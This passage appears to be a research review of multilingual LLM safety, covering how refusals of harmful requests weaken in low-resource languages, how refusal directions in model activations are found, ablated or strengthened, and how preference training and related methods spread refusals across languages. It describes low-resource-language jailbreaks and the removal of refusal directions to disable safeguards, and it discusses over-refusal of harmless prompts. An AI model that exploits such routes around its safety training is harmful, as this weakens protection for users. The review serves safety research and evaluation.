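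The researchers then removed the tricks and reduced each prompt to one or two plain sentences. The average difference between the languages almost vanished, but only because five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 percentage points on average, while five open models complied more often, by 6 points. Translation had evidently weakened the tricks, which had hidden an ordinary language gap in the open models. Most MultiJail prompts are already short and direct, so this effect is probably smaller there. The extra safety in Korean also came with more refusals of harmless requests, in some models up to about twice as many as in English.

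### Why other studies find larger gaps

Much of the disagreement comes from which models were tested. Zhang and colleagues tested only commercial services, mostly the smaller and faster models in each family. On the same MultiJail prompts, *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) found that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, were substantially less safe outside English. Fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions in a single language made them even less safe. Lee and colleagues also reran MultiJail on recent models and found that most had similar unsafe rates in high-resource and low-resource languages.

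Knowing the model still isn't enough to predict whether it will be less safe in English or in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that the Llama model in their tests failed most often in English. DeepSeek was least safe in English on MultiJail, and DeepSeek V3.2 also did slightly worse in English on *AIR-BENCH Live*, but V3.2 was among the open models that complied more often with plain requests in Korean. Grok 4.3, a newer model than those in the MultiJail study, scored 0.72 on *AIR-BENCH Live* both in English and overall. Grok's weakness in English may therefore be specific to earlier versions or to the MultiJail prompts.

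Zhang and colleagues' finding that language hardly matters is also limited to ten languages, and it may not hold for rarer ones such as Hmong. The rarest language in their study is Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers. They had no data on Zulu or Hmong, or on most of the 78 low-resource languages that Migone tested. Their results hint that the problem could be worse in rarer languages. The share of non-anchor prompts that were harder to handle safely than in English was 44% in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Those seven include Bengali, which is also low-resource, so scarcity of text is at best a rough guide to how much harder prompts are to handle safely.

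Finally, Migone's measure cannot show that a model is safer in another language than in English. Suppose a model answers 35 of 100 requests unsafely in English and 19 in Bengali, close to the figures for the non-reasoning versions of Grok. If 10 of those 19 got safe replies in English, the bypass rate is 10 out of the 65 requests answered safely in English, or 15%, even though the model is much safer in Bengali overall. The any-language measure behind the 79% figure for GPT-4 has a similar limit, because adding a language can raise it but never lower it. Neither measure can show whether a model is less safe for an ordinary Bengali speaker than for an English speaker.

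### Refusals that depend on the framing

The language can also change refusals in opposite directions within the same set of models. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They asked the questions in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish. The models were supposed to pick a point on the survey's answer scale, and declining to do so counted as a refusal. Under one framing, the model had to imagine being a person of a given nationality, and under the other, it had to say how an average person from that country would respond.

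Switching from English to the local language made refusals less common with the first framing and more common with the second. Zahraei and colleagues argue that mostly English safety training would produce this pattern, because it would leave models misjudging what is risky in these languages rather than make them uniformly more or less cautious. The Korean results fit this reading, since the closed models refused more harmful requests in Korean but also handled harmless ones worse.

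The reversal doesn't appear, however, on the questions that safety training is most likely to target. On 29 questions about subjects such as gay rights, domestic violence and religious tolerance, refusals fell under both framings, from 24.1% to 16.2% when the model played a person from the country and from 17.6% to 16.4% when it described the average person. The overall rise under the second framing presumably comes from the milder questions, where a refusal is more likely to be a mistake. The results on the sensitive questions still show that the same change of language can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how someone phrases the request.

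None of these questions asks for help with anything harmful, so the study is only indirect evidence about harmful requests. Its refusal counts are also rough. Human annotators checked 500 replies that the automatic judge had labeled as refusals and found that 27% contained an answer, often a number surrounded by disclaimers. Most of these errors came from a few wordy models. If such models hedge more in one language than in another, some of the apparent change in refusals is only a change in wording.

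## What models register internally when they fail to refuse

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have missed the harm, or registered it and answered anyway. Both failures can produce the same reply, so tests of replies can't distinguish them. Researchers can also examine the numbers an open model computes while it processes a prompt. In many languages where refusal rates drop sharply, those numbers still differ between harmful and harmless requests. The difference is smaller than in English, but studies disagree about how much.

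### Harmfulness as a direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each list contains 3,584 numbers. Researchers usually examine the list for the last token of the prompt, because the reply starts from there.

They run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the activations for each set at one layer, and subtract:

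direction = mean activations on harmful prompts − mean activations on harmless prompts

After scaling the direction to a length of 1, researchers can score any new prompt by projecting its activations onto the direction. This means multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the products. A higher score means the prompt lies further toward the harmful side.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and that English prompts averaged (0, 0) when harmless and (4, 3) when harmful. The difference, (4, 3), has a length of 5, so the scaled direction is (0.8, 0.6). A new prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, a little under halfway between the harmless average of 0 and the harmful average of 5.

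A high score shows only that the activations contain information related to harm. To test whether refusals depend on that information, researchers remove the component that carries it from the activations, or add more of it, and measure how the refusal rate changes.

### Transfer between languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the PolyRefuse dataset to test whether a direction found in one language works in others. Its harmful prompts come from AdvBench and two other English collections, and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They used Google Translate to translate all the prompts into 13 more languages.

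When Wang and colleagues removed the English direction, models from several developers stopped refusing most harmful requests in every language. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect. Adding a direction, rather than removing it, reduced harmful compliance to nearly zero in most languages. Directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. They conclude that refusals share one mechanism across "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses reliably.

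The results were different for Yoruba, the one clearly low-resource language in the set. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B only about halved its compliance in Yoruba.

If the mechanism is shared, something else must explain why refusals fail. Wang and colleagues point to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, but their measure of separation is a poor guide to which languages will fail. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 for two tight, distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Llama scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German, yet it complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. It scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, even though it refused harmful requests far less reliably in Yoruba.

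### Harm registered without a refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages. It uses MultiJail's cut-offs, which put Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba in the low-resource group. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
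|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The researchers then computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and used it to score prompts in all 23. They measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused.

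Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource ones, so fewer of them reached the range where the models refuse. When the researchers added more of the direction, many refusals came back, though low-resource languages needed more of it. Aziz and colleagues conclude that these models often register the harm but fail to refuse.

### A much smaller signal in four African languages

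Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) come close to the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Their dataset, LoDNA, is based on Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a model should decline. They translated these requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with Google Translate. Native speakers corrected the translations and then wrote a localized version of each prompt.

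For each language they computed the difference between harmful and harmless averages and measured how much of the English difference it reproduces:

retained component = (English difference · target-language difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference) × 100%

The dot stands for the same multiplying and adding as before. A value of 100% means that harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. A negative value means that harmful prompts score lower, on average, than harmless ones. These are the results for the literal translations:

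| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10% of the English signal, and half the values are negative. The localized prompts gave values within about 3 points of these. This similarity isn't strong evidence about local harms, because localization sometimes changed very little. In one Swahili pair, the versions differ only in the word for "fake".

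### How far both results can hold

The two studies measure different things. AUC depends on how well the scores sort harmful prompts from harmless ones, while the retained component depends on how far apart the two groups' averages are. Even when the averages are close, the scores can still sort prompts well if they vary little within each group.

To continue the example, suppose that prompts in another language average 0 when harmless and 0.5 when harmful, and that both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The gap of 0.5 is only 10% of the English gap of 5, but it is 2.5 times the standard deviation, which gives an AUC of about 0.96. A model that refuses only above 2.5, the English midpoint, would refuse almost none of the harmful prompts. With a threshold of 0.25, it would refuse about 89% of them and 11% of the harmless ones.

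Oppong and colleagues' small positive values are therefore compatible with the high AUCs, but their negative values are not. If harmful prompts score lower on average and the two groups have similar spreads, the AUC has to be below 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above that even in their weakest languages. Both teams tested Amharic and Swahili on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three of those four combinations have negative values in the table above. The discrepancy must come from differences between the experiments.

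| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | AdvBench and two similar collections, translated | Do-Not-Answer, translated and corrected, plus localized versions |
| Harmless prompts | The same Alpaca instructions in every language | Existing datasets that differ between languages |
| Reference direction | Ten high-resource languages together | English only |
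| Layer | 15 for Qwen, 10 for Llama, 20 for Gemma | 16 for all three models |

The harmless prompts are the most likely cause. PolyRefuse uses the same harmless prompts in every language, so subtracting their average leaves a comparable difference each time. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of English–Twi parallel text, and the rest from multilingual instruction data. Their differences also reflect topic, length and style, which could outweigh a small harm signal and reverse its sign. They subtracted the same harmless average from the literal and localized prompts, which may also be why the two looked almost identical (cosine similarity of 0.95 or more, where 1 is the same direction).

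The choice of layer can't explain much for Qwen, where the two teams read neighboring layers, but it may matter for Llama. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, broke the activations of three models into separate features and compared them across eight languages. Languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but those features were most informative about harmful replies in the late layers. The overlap between safety features and features that identify the language also varied by model. Reading a single fixed layer can therefore understate the signal in one model but not in another.

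The reference direction probably helped Aziz and colleagues too, because averaging it over ten languages makes it less dependent on features specific to English. In Qwen and Gemma, removing this averaged direction reduced refusals more than removing the English one did. Calculating the retained component on PolyRefuse's matched prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the data.

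### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

PolyRefuse's harmless prompts are ordinary instructions that look nothing like AdvBench's requests, so a classifier might separate the two sets without detecting harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found that prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 on a sample from AdvBench and Alpaca.

They trained a classifier on a model's English activations and tested it in nine other languages, first with those easy prompts and then with XSTest. XSTest contains harmless requests worded like harmful ones, similar to the question from someone locked out of their own house. These are the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B in English and five of the other languages:

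| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The classifier seems to work almost perfectly in every language tested when the prompts are easy. With look-alikes, it still works in French but is close to chance in Amharic. Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use, gave similar results. Some of what Aziz and colleagues count as registered harm in low-resource languages may therefore be a difference in style or subject.

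Bad translation could produce the same pattern, so Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The similarity was nearly the same for Telugu and Vietnamese, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese. This check can miss errors in XSTest prompts that depend on a double meaning, such as "killing" a computer program. A literal translation can turn that into a real killing, and translating it back restores the English phrase. The same problem could affect French and Vietnamese, though, where the scores hardly fell.

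Another possible cause is that tokenizers break text in some languages into many more pieces. Qwen's tokenizer used about eight pieces in Telugu for every English word. Differences in tokenization accounted for roughly half the link between resource level and the drop in AUC, but nine languages are too few to separate the two effects. The paper also describes XSTest's harmful prompts as safe at one point, although the group sizes match the benchmark's split of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.

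Even with suitable harmless prompts, a high AUC can make recognition look better than it is. In the worked example, where the AUC is 0.96, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts catches only 57% of harmful ones. At an AUC of 0.85, under the same bell-curve assumption, it catches about 19%. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) recommends reporting this kind of detection rate alongside AUC and stating which harmless prompts were used. For Gemma 3, the AUC was only 0.057 lower in the instruction-trained version than in the base model, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 75% to 18%.

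### The least-resourced languages

It was unclear from PolyRefuse's original 14 languages whether Yoruba was a special case. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Bashkir, Belarusian and Tajik and tested Qwen2.5-14B on them. The compliance rate here is the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse.

| Language | Compliance rate | Silhouette score |
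|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

These rates include replies that neither refuse nor help. In Belarusian, the attack success rate was about 16%.

Belarusian behaved much like a high-resource language. Its refusal direction was close to the English one, and adding the English direction reduced compliance to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, the same intervention left compliance above 40%. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik also had far less effect in other languages. Removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English only from 4.9% to 5.9%. The transfer that Wang and colleagues found therefore doesn't extend to Bashkir and Tajik as source languages, and Yoruba is also an exception.

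The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova measured transfer, but the two were better aligned at about layers 35 to 40. In Tajik, alignment was best at about layers 20 to 25. Measuring at only one layer can therefore miss a shared signal that is present at others. The study covers one model and uses machine translation. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, which made the Bashkir checks the least certain.

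Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, take a middle position. They tested three models in 18 languages with 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench, each paired with a harmless prompt of similar structure and length. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence is paired with a request for one encouraging peace. They also trained a separate classifier for each language, which can detect information about harm even if it lies along a different direction from the English one.

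In the two-number example, suppose the harmful-minus-harmless difference in another language is (−0.3, 0.4). Its retained component is zero, because −0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 0. The two groups are still 0.5 apart, and a classifier trained in that language could separate them.

The classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.85 in the upper three of *Minionese*'s four resource tiers. The third tier includes Swahili, in which Qwen complied with 96% of the translated harmful requests and Aya with 95%. In the lowest tier, the classifiers fell close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that models often register harm too weakly to trigger a refusal, and that they lose the signal in the lowest-resource languages.

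This fits most of the evidence. But Aziz and colleagues found a usable signal in Yoruba, perhaps because they read earlier layers or because their harmless prompts were easier. The high AUCs in the third tier may also partly reflect vocabulary, since a classifier can distinguish "violence" from "peace" without judging the whole request.

### What this means for training data

If a model registers harm in Khmer but its threshold for refusal is too high, a few Khmer examples might be enough to correct it. Aziz and colleagues tested this by using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts to choose a threshold for each low-resource language. They then strengthened the direction for prompts above the threshold and removed it for prompts below. Averaged over three models and six languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while over-refusal rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

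Much of the gain needed no examples in the target language. With a threshold from high-resource data alone, the models refused an average of 54.5% of harmful requests and 10.1% of harmless ones. This threshold helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse than with no intervention. Llama improved only with the target-language examples.

The remaining failures also differ between models. For Gemma, 94% of them were harmful prompts that the classifier had missed, so better recognition or a better threshold could help. For Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged about two-thirds of the prompts that the model still didn't refuse, so recalibrating the threshold wouldn't fix most of these failures. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, but Qwen refused only 32%.

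The result also held on IndoSafety, a benchmark of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that includes regional sensitivities. The classifiers missed about 2% to 3% of 1,316 region-specific prompts. But the harmless prompts used for comparison were again ordinary instructions, so the classifiers may have detected sensitive subjects rather than harm. Including harmless questions about regional religious practices would make the test harder.

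These results measure what the activations contain, and they don't show that training on 64 dialogues per language would have the same effect. The over-refusal rate is also likely to be higher on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, especially in Amharic, where Balani and Panda's classifier could barely distinguish the two. For languages like this, a few examples are unlikely to be enough, and the model needs more data in the language itself, including these look-alike harmless prompts. Training experiments test this more directly, including some that retrain models whose refusals researchers had removed.

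Some failures start earlier, when a model doesn't understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify what a request was trying to achieve for 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0–48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. In English, 70.1% of the models' non-harmful replies were refusals, compared with 23.3–60.8% in the six other languages tested. More refusal examples would do little for requests that a model can't understand, since it first needs more ordinary text in the language.

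## How many languages refusal training has to cover

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested how far refusals spread between languages using RefusEU, their dataset of paired refusals and harmful answers in 12 European languages. They trained a larger and a smaller model on different sets of these languages, then tested each in all 12. The larger model needed examples in all 12 to refuse reliably in the smaller languages. The smaller model did at least as well with English examples alone, though partly because it stopped replying in the user's language. Other methods extend English refusals to other languages with much less new text, provided the model already understands the target language.

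### The training pairs

For most of the requests in RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues gave a language model a crime, a writing style and a target language, and it wrote the harmful request directly in that language rather than translating it. The share of requests that counted as unsafe depended on the model, especially in smaller languages. In a trial, 73.8% of Llama 3.1 70B's English requests counted as unsafe, but only 20.6% of its Slovenian ones. For Mistral Small, the figures were 97.6% and 71.0%.

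The filter for replies was stricter on refusals than on harmful answers. A pair stayed in the dataset only if both guard models labeled the refusal safe, but only one had to label the harmful answer unsafe. The manual audit confirmed every refusal, but not every harmful answer. Out of 100 supposedly harmful answers per language, the auditor judged 96 dangerous in Polish and 93 in English, but only 63 each in French and Latvian, and 57 in German. Many pairs in French, Latvian and German therefore contrast a refusal with an answer that is vague or off the point.

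Each language has 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests, with 100 requests for each of the 14 harm categories. The training pairs are spread much less evenly, with 350 per language for violent crime, 48 for hate and 35 for suicide and self-harm.

### Direct preference optimization

The researchers trained their models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate model to score the replies. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss. For one pair, it is:

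loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(r | x) ÷ π₀(r | x)) − log(π(h | x) ÷ π₀(h | x))])

Here x is the request, r is the refusal and h is the harmful answer. π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which was 0.1 in these experiments, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer, compared with the frozen copy.

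Before training, both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then raises the log probability of the refusal by 10 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 20, the bracket becomes 10 − (−20) = 30, and multiplying by β gives 3. Since σ(3) is 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.05. These changes are spread over many tokens, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In an answer of 100 tokens, a drop of 20 in log probability makes each token only about 18% less likely on average.

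The loss depends only on how likely the refusal is relative to the harmful answer, so a model can reduce it by making the harmful answer less likely without making the refusal more likely.

### Four mixtures of languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues started from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Other developers had already disabled the models' refusals by deleting the refusal direction, so nearly all later refusals came from the new training. The researchers trained each model on four mixtures. The table gives attack success rates on the RefusEU test set, where the low-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

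| Training data | Pairs | 8B, all languages | 8B, low-resource | 70B, all languages | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.38% | 58.99% | 67.93% | 68.69% |
| Balanced (all 12 languages) | 34,668 | 3.52% | 5.98% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| High-resource only (six languages) | 17,334 | 3.20% | 3.85% | 2.89% | 5.18% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 3.29% | 5.12% | 9.06% |
| No English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.89% | 2.01% | 2.86% |

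Training the 70B model on only English pairs almost completely restored refusals in English, where the attack success rate fell to 0.05%. But the model still gave harmful answers to 13.54% of requests in Slovak and 19.80% in Slovenian. With balanced data, those rates were 0.71% and 1.47%. Meta's official release, which has the company's own safety training, gave harmful answers to 7.43% of requests in Slovenian, so the English-only version was much less safe in that language.

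For the 8B model, however, the balanced mixture did worst of the four in the paper's table, although the paper states that balanced data gave the lowest rates for both models. The researchers tested only the 8B model on two existing toxicity benchmarks. On RTP-LX, the rate was 2.23% with balanced data and 0.99% with English only, and on PolygloToxicityPrompts the two rates were practically equal. Differences this small might not recur in a second training run, but nothing in these results suggests that a small model needs all 12 languages.

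Even the clear result for the 70B model has two possible explanations. The balanced mixture covers 12 times as many languages as the English one, but it also has 12 times as many pairs, and the model trained on each mixture for three passes. Some of the improvement in Slovenian could come from training on more refusals, regardless of language. A fairer test would compare 2,889 English pairs with 2,889 pairs divided among the 12 languages, or about 240 in each.

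The closest comparison to such a test is between the balanced mixture and the one without English, since they differ in size by only a twelfth. Leaving out English raised the 70B model's average from 0.47% to 2.01%. Much of that increase came from Polish, which went from 0.55% to 8.25% even though both mixtures contained the same Polish pairs. The English examples evidently helped the 70B model in other languages. In the 8B model, leaving them out slightly improved the average.

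Whatever the mixture, these models had already learned to refuse before the experiment, and deleting one direction may have left much of that training intact. The results therefore show how easily a model relearns refusals, which may take fewer examples than learning them for the first time. Experiments that start from base models avoid this problem. The two models may also differ in more than size, because the 8B starting point is NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, a community model whose name suggests that its developers changed more than its refusals.

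The study doesn't measure over-refusal, although every training pair rewards a refusal. Scores on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, hardly changed. But the researchers gave the models 50 harmless writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or making a polite request, and after balanced training, the 70B model's average correctness score in low-resource languages fell from 4.15 to 3.31 out of 5. Over-refusal could explain some of that drop. The size of the drop is uncertain because a model assigned the scores and parts of the published tables repeat the same values for fluency and correctness.

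### Transfer from one language to another

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately, using 2,889 pairs in every run. The table shows the attack success rates for six of the 12 languages.

| Trained on | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94% | 0.43% | 0.36% | 2.04% | 2.41% | 6.16% |
| Spanish | 6.61% | 0.79% | 1.93% | 6.03% | 7.60% | 23.75% |
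| Portuguese | 5.29% | 2.07% | 4.86% | 6.41% | 7.81% | 26.07% |
| Polish | 12.00% | 4.71% | 5.29% | 3.43% | 5.60% | 19.64% |
| Czech | 10.50% | 5.14% | 5.36% | 3.88% | 1.24% | 18.82% |
| Latvian | 35.00% | 26.07% | 22.07% | 33.00% | 23.89% | 8.07% |

Refusals don't transfer reliably between related languages. They transfer well between Spanish and Portuguese, and fairly well between Polish and Czech. But the model trained on Latvian gave harmful answers to 18.04% of requests in Lithuanian, Latvian's closest living relative, and the one trained on Italian did so for 12.36% of requests in Spanish.

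Transfer between two languages also depends heavily on which one is used for training. The model gave harmful answers to 6.16% of requests in Latvian after training on English, but to 35% of requests in English, presumably the language it knows best, after training on Latvian. For seven of the other 11 languages, including Latvian, English examples worked better than examples in the language being tested.

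This is more likely due to Llama's limited proficiency in Latvian than to the weaker harmful answers in the Latvian pairs. The harmful answers in the German pairs were weaker still, yet German refusals transferred better than Spanish ones. The model may have learned to associate refusal with particular Latvian words rather than with the harm they describe. Ivanova found a similar asymmetry for Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen's activations. English looks like the best choice for this model if a developer can include examples in only one language.

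### Refusals in the wrong language

The 8B model had low attack success rates, but after the new training it often replied in a language other than the user's. Before that training, it replied in the right language to 84% of requests in low-resource languages. This fell to just under half after English-only training, and to 23.4% in Slovak. Balanced data helped only partly. With that mixture, the model replied in French to 22.3% of French requests, although a twelfth of its training pairs were in French. The 70B model nearly always replied in the right language, whichever mixture it was trained on. Its lowest figure was 86.1%, for Italian after balanced training.

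The DPO loss may be partly responsible. Both replies in a French pair are in French, so training never rewards a French refusal over an English one. It can therefore shift probability from the harmful French answer to English refusals. Pairs that rank a French refusal above an English one might correct the drift into English, but Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that requiring a small model to reply in the user's language can make it less safe.

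The results for Slovak suggest that some models had low rates of harmful answers partly because they replied in another language. The model trained on French gave harmful answers to only 1.87% of Slovak requests, but just 7.6% of its replies were in Slovak. The one trained on Italian replied in Slovak 78.6% of the time and gave harmful answers to 25.32% of the requests. Most of the other single-language models fell between these two, and those that replied in Slovak more often generally gave more harmful answers. The exceptions were the models trained on Lithuanian and Latvian, which rarely replied in Slovak but still gave harmful answers fairly often. The pattern is weaker for Polish requests, so switching languages can't account for all the low rates.

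Language switching may help explain why English-only data worked better for the small model than for the large one. In Slovenian, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 2.09% of requests and used Slovenian in 43.7% of its replies. The 70B model always used Slovenian, and 19.80% of its answers were harmful. Even if all the small model's harmful answers were in Slovenian, they would make up only 4.8% of its Slovenian replies, so switching is probably not the whole explanation.

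A refusal in English still withholds the harmful answer, but a Slovak speaker who doesn't read English won't understand it. GPT-OSS-20B, the safest open model in the study, almost always refuses with the same English sentence, whatever language the user writes in. Its attack success rate stayed below 2% in all 12 languages, so it would score almost perfectly on a test that counts only harmful answers.

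### Spreading English refusals with less new text

RefusEU required a request, a refusal and a harmful answer in every language. Several newer methods need less of this data because they build on the refusals a model already gives in English.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* uses two copies of the same model as teacher and student. For example, the student gets a harmful request in Bengali, and the teacher gets the same request with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before replying in Bengali. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's, so nobody has to write or translate Bengali replies. Tokens count for more where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs, which tends to emphasize the words that make up a refusal.

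The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Across the ten languages of MultiJail, including English, the average attack success rate for Llama 3 8B fell from 21.21% to 2.03%. In Swahili, which wasn't in the training data, it fell from 69.52% to 4.13%. The method still needs harmful requests in several languages with accurate English versions. The study lists the method's data cost as $0, compared with $1,200 for preference pairs, but the $0 figure covers only replies. The translated requests came from an existing benchmark, XSafety, and producing them for a new language would cost money.

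Self-distillation helped Qwen3-8B much less in Swahili, where the attack success rate fell only from 94.92% to 63.81%. Most of the remaining failures were invalid replies, which count as successful attacks in this study, and only 6.67% of replies were unsafe. The model reasoned safely in English but couldn't write a usable answer in Swahili.

*LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no safety examples in the target language. It first finds the layer where activations depend most on a request's meaning and least on its language, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. It then trains a small classifier on that layer's activations to label requests as harmful or harmless, and trains the model to use the classifier's output when it replies. Finding the layer still takes some requests in several languages, but machine translations were good enough.

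All the safety training data were in English, Chinese and Korean. Across ten languages and two benchmarks, LASA, which uses a classifier, cut the average attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 24.7% to 2.8%. Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the classifier, since KTO, an ordinary preference method, reached 4.4% with the same three training languages. The classifier made a bigger difference in Swahili, where the rate fell from 52% to 22% with KTO and to 12% with LASA.

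The approach relies on the model understanding the language. In tests of the Qwen2.5 models, the classifier was more accurate in Swahili when the model scored higher on a Swahili knowledge test. Yang and colleagues tested only requests that were plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so it isn't clear how well the classifier would handle harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which were the hardest case for Balani and Panda's classifier.

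Two other methods change only a small part of the model. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons (single rows or columns of the attention-layer weights) that matter when Llama refuses harmful English requests but not when it answers ordinary ones. They trained only these neurons, about 0.5% of all parameters, on 802 harmful English requests with safe replies and on translations of both. The attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail fell from 31.47% to 2.22%. Unlike self-distillation, this method needs refusals as well as requests in the target languages, although both can be machine translations.

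The same study also tested training on English examples alone, and the results differed sharply between models. Llama's rate on MultiJail fell to 10.98%, but Qwen3-8B's rose slightly, from 19.86% to 21.72%, and Gemma 2 9B's more than doubled, from 10.93% to 23.49%. English refusal training can therefore weaken refusals that a model already gives in other languages. Developers who train only in English need to test the other languages after training, even if the model was already safe in them.

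Leaving out a single language did much less damage. When Llama trained on every language except Bengali, its attack success rate in Bengali fell from 65.71% to 12.80% on one of the study's two benchmarks and from 72.88% to 15.23% on the other. Adding the Bengali examples reduced the rates further, to 0.57% and 6.03%. Examples in other languages can evidently prevent most of the failures, but a language's own examples still prevent more than half of those that remain.

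Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, applied the same idea to connected neurons in neighboring layers, which they call pathways. They also used translated requests and replies, and updated less than 1% of the parameters. Llama 3.1 8B's rate on MultiJail fell from 34.92% to 4.58%.

Miao and colleagues also trained the same number of randomly chosen pathways to check whether the selection mattered. Across the languages in that comparison, Llama's rate fell from 31.91% to 8.96% with random pathways and to 4.97% with the selected ones, so most of its improvement came from the translated examples rather than the choice of pathways. The choice mattered far more for Qwen3-8B, whose rate fell from 28.11% to 26.94% with random pathways and to 8.29% with the selected ones.

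These experiments suggest that refusal examples in three or four varied languages can protect many others, as long as the model understands them well. A developer therefore doesn't need a full set of refusal dialogues in every language. Bengali and Swahili still have the most failures, and the experiments didn't test any of these methods on languages as low-resource as Bashkir or Hmong.

### Safety dialogues in pretraining

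All of these methods add refusals after the model has learned its languages. Refusals might transfer to more languages if training included them during pretraining, or in the final stage of pretraining, often called mid-training, while the model was still learning how languages correspond. There is little evidence on this, and the best-documented dataset for the purpose comes from English text.

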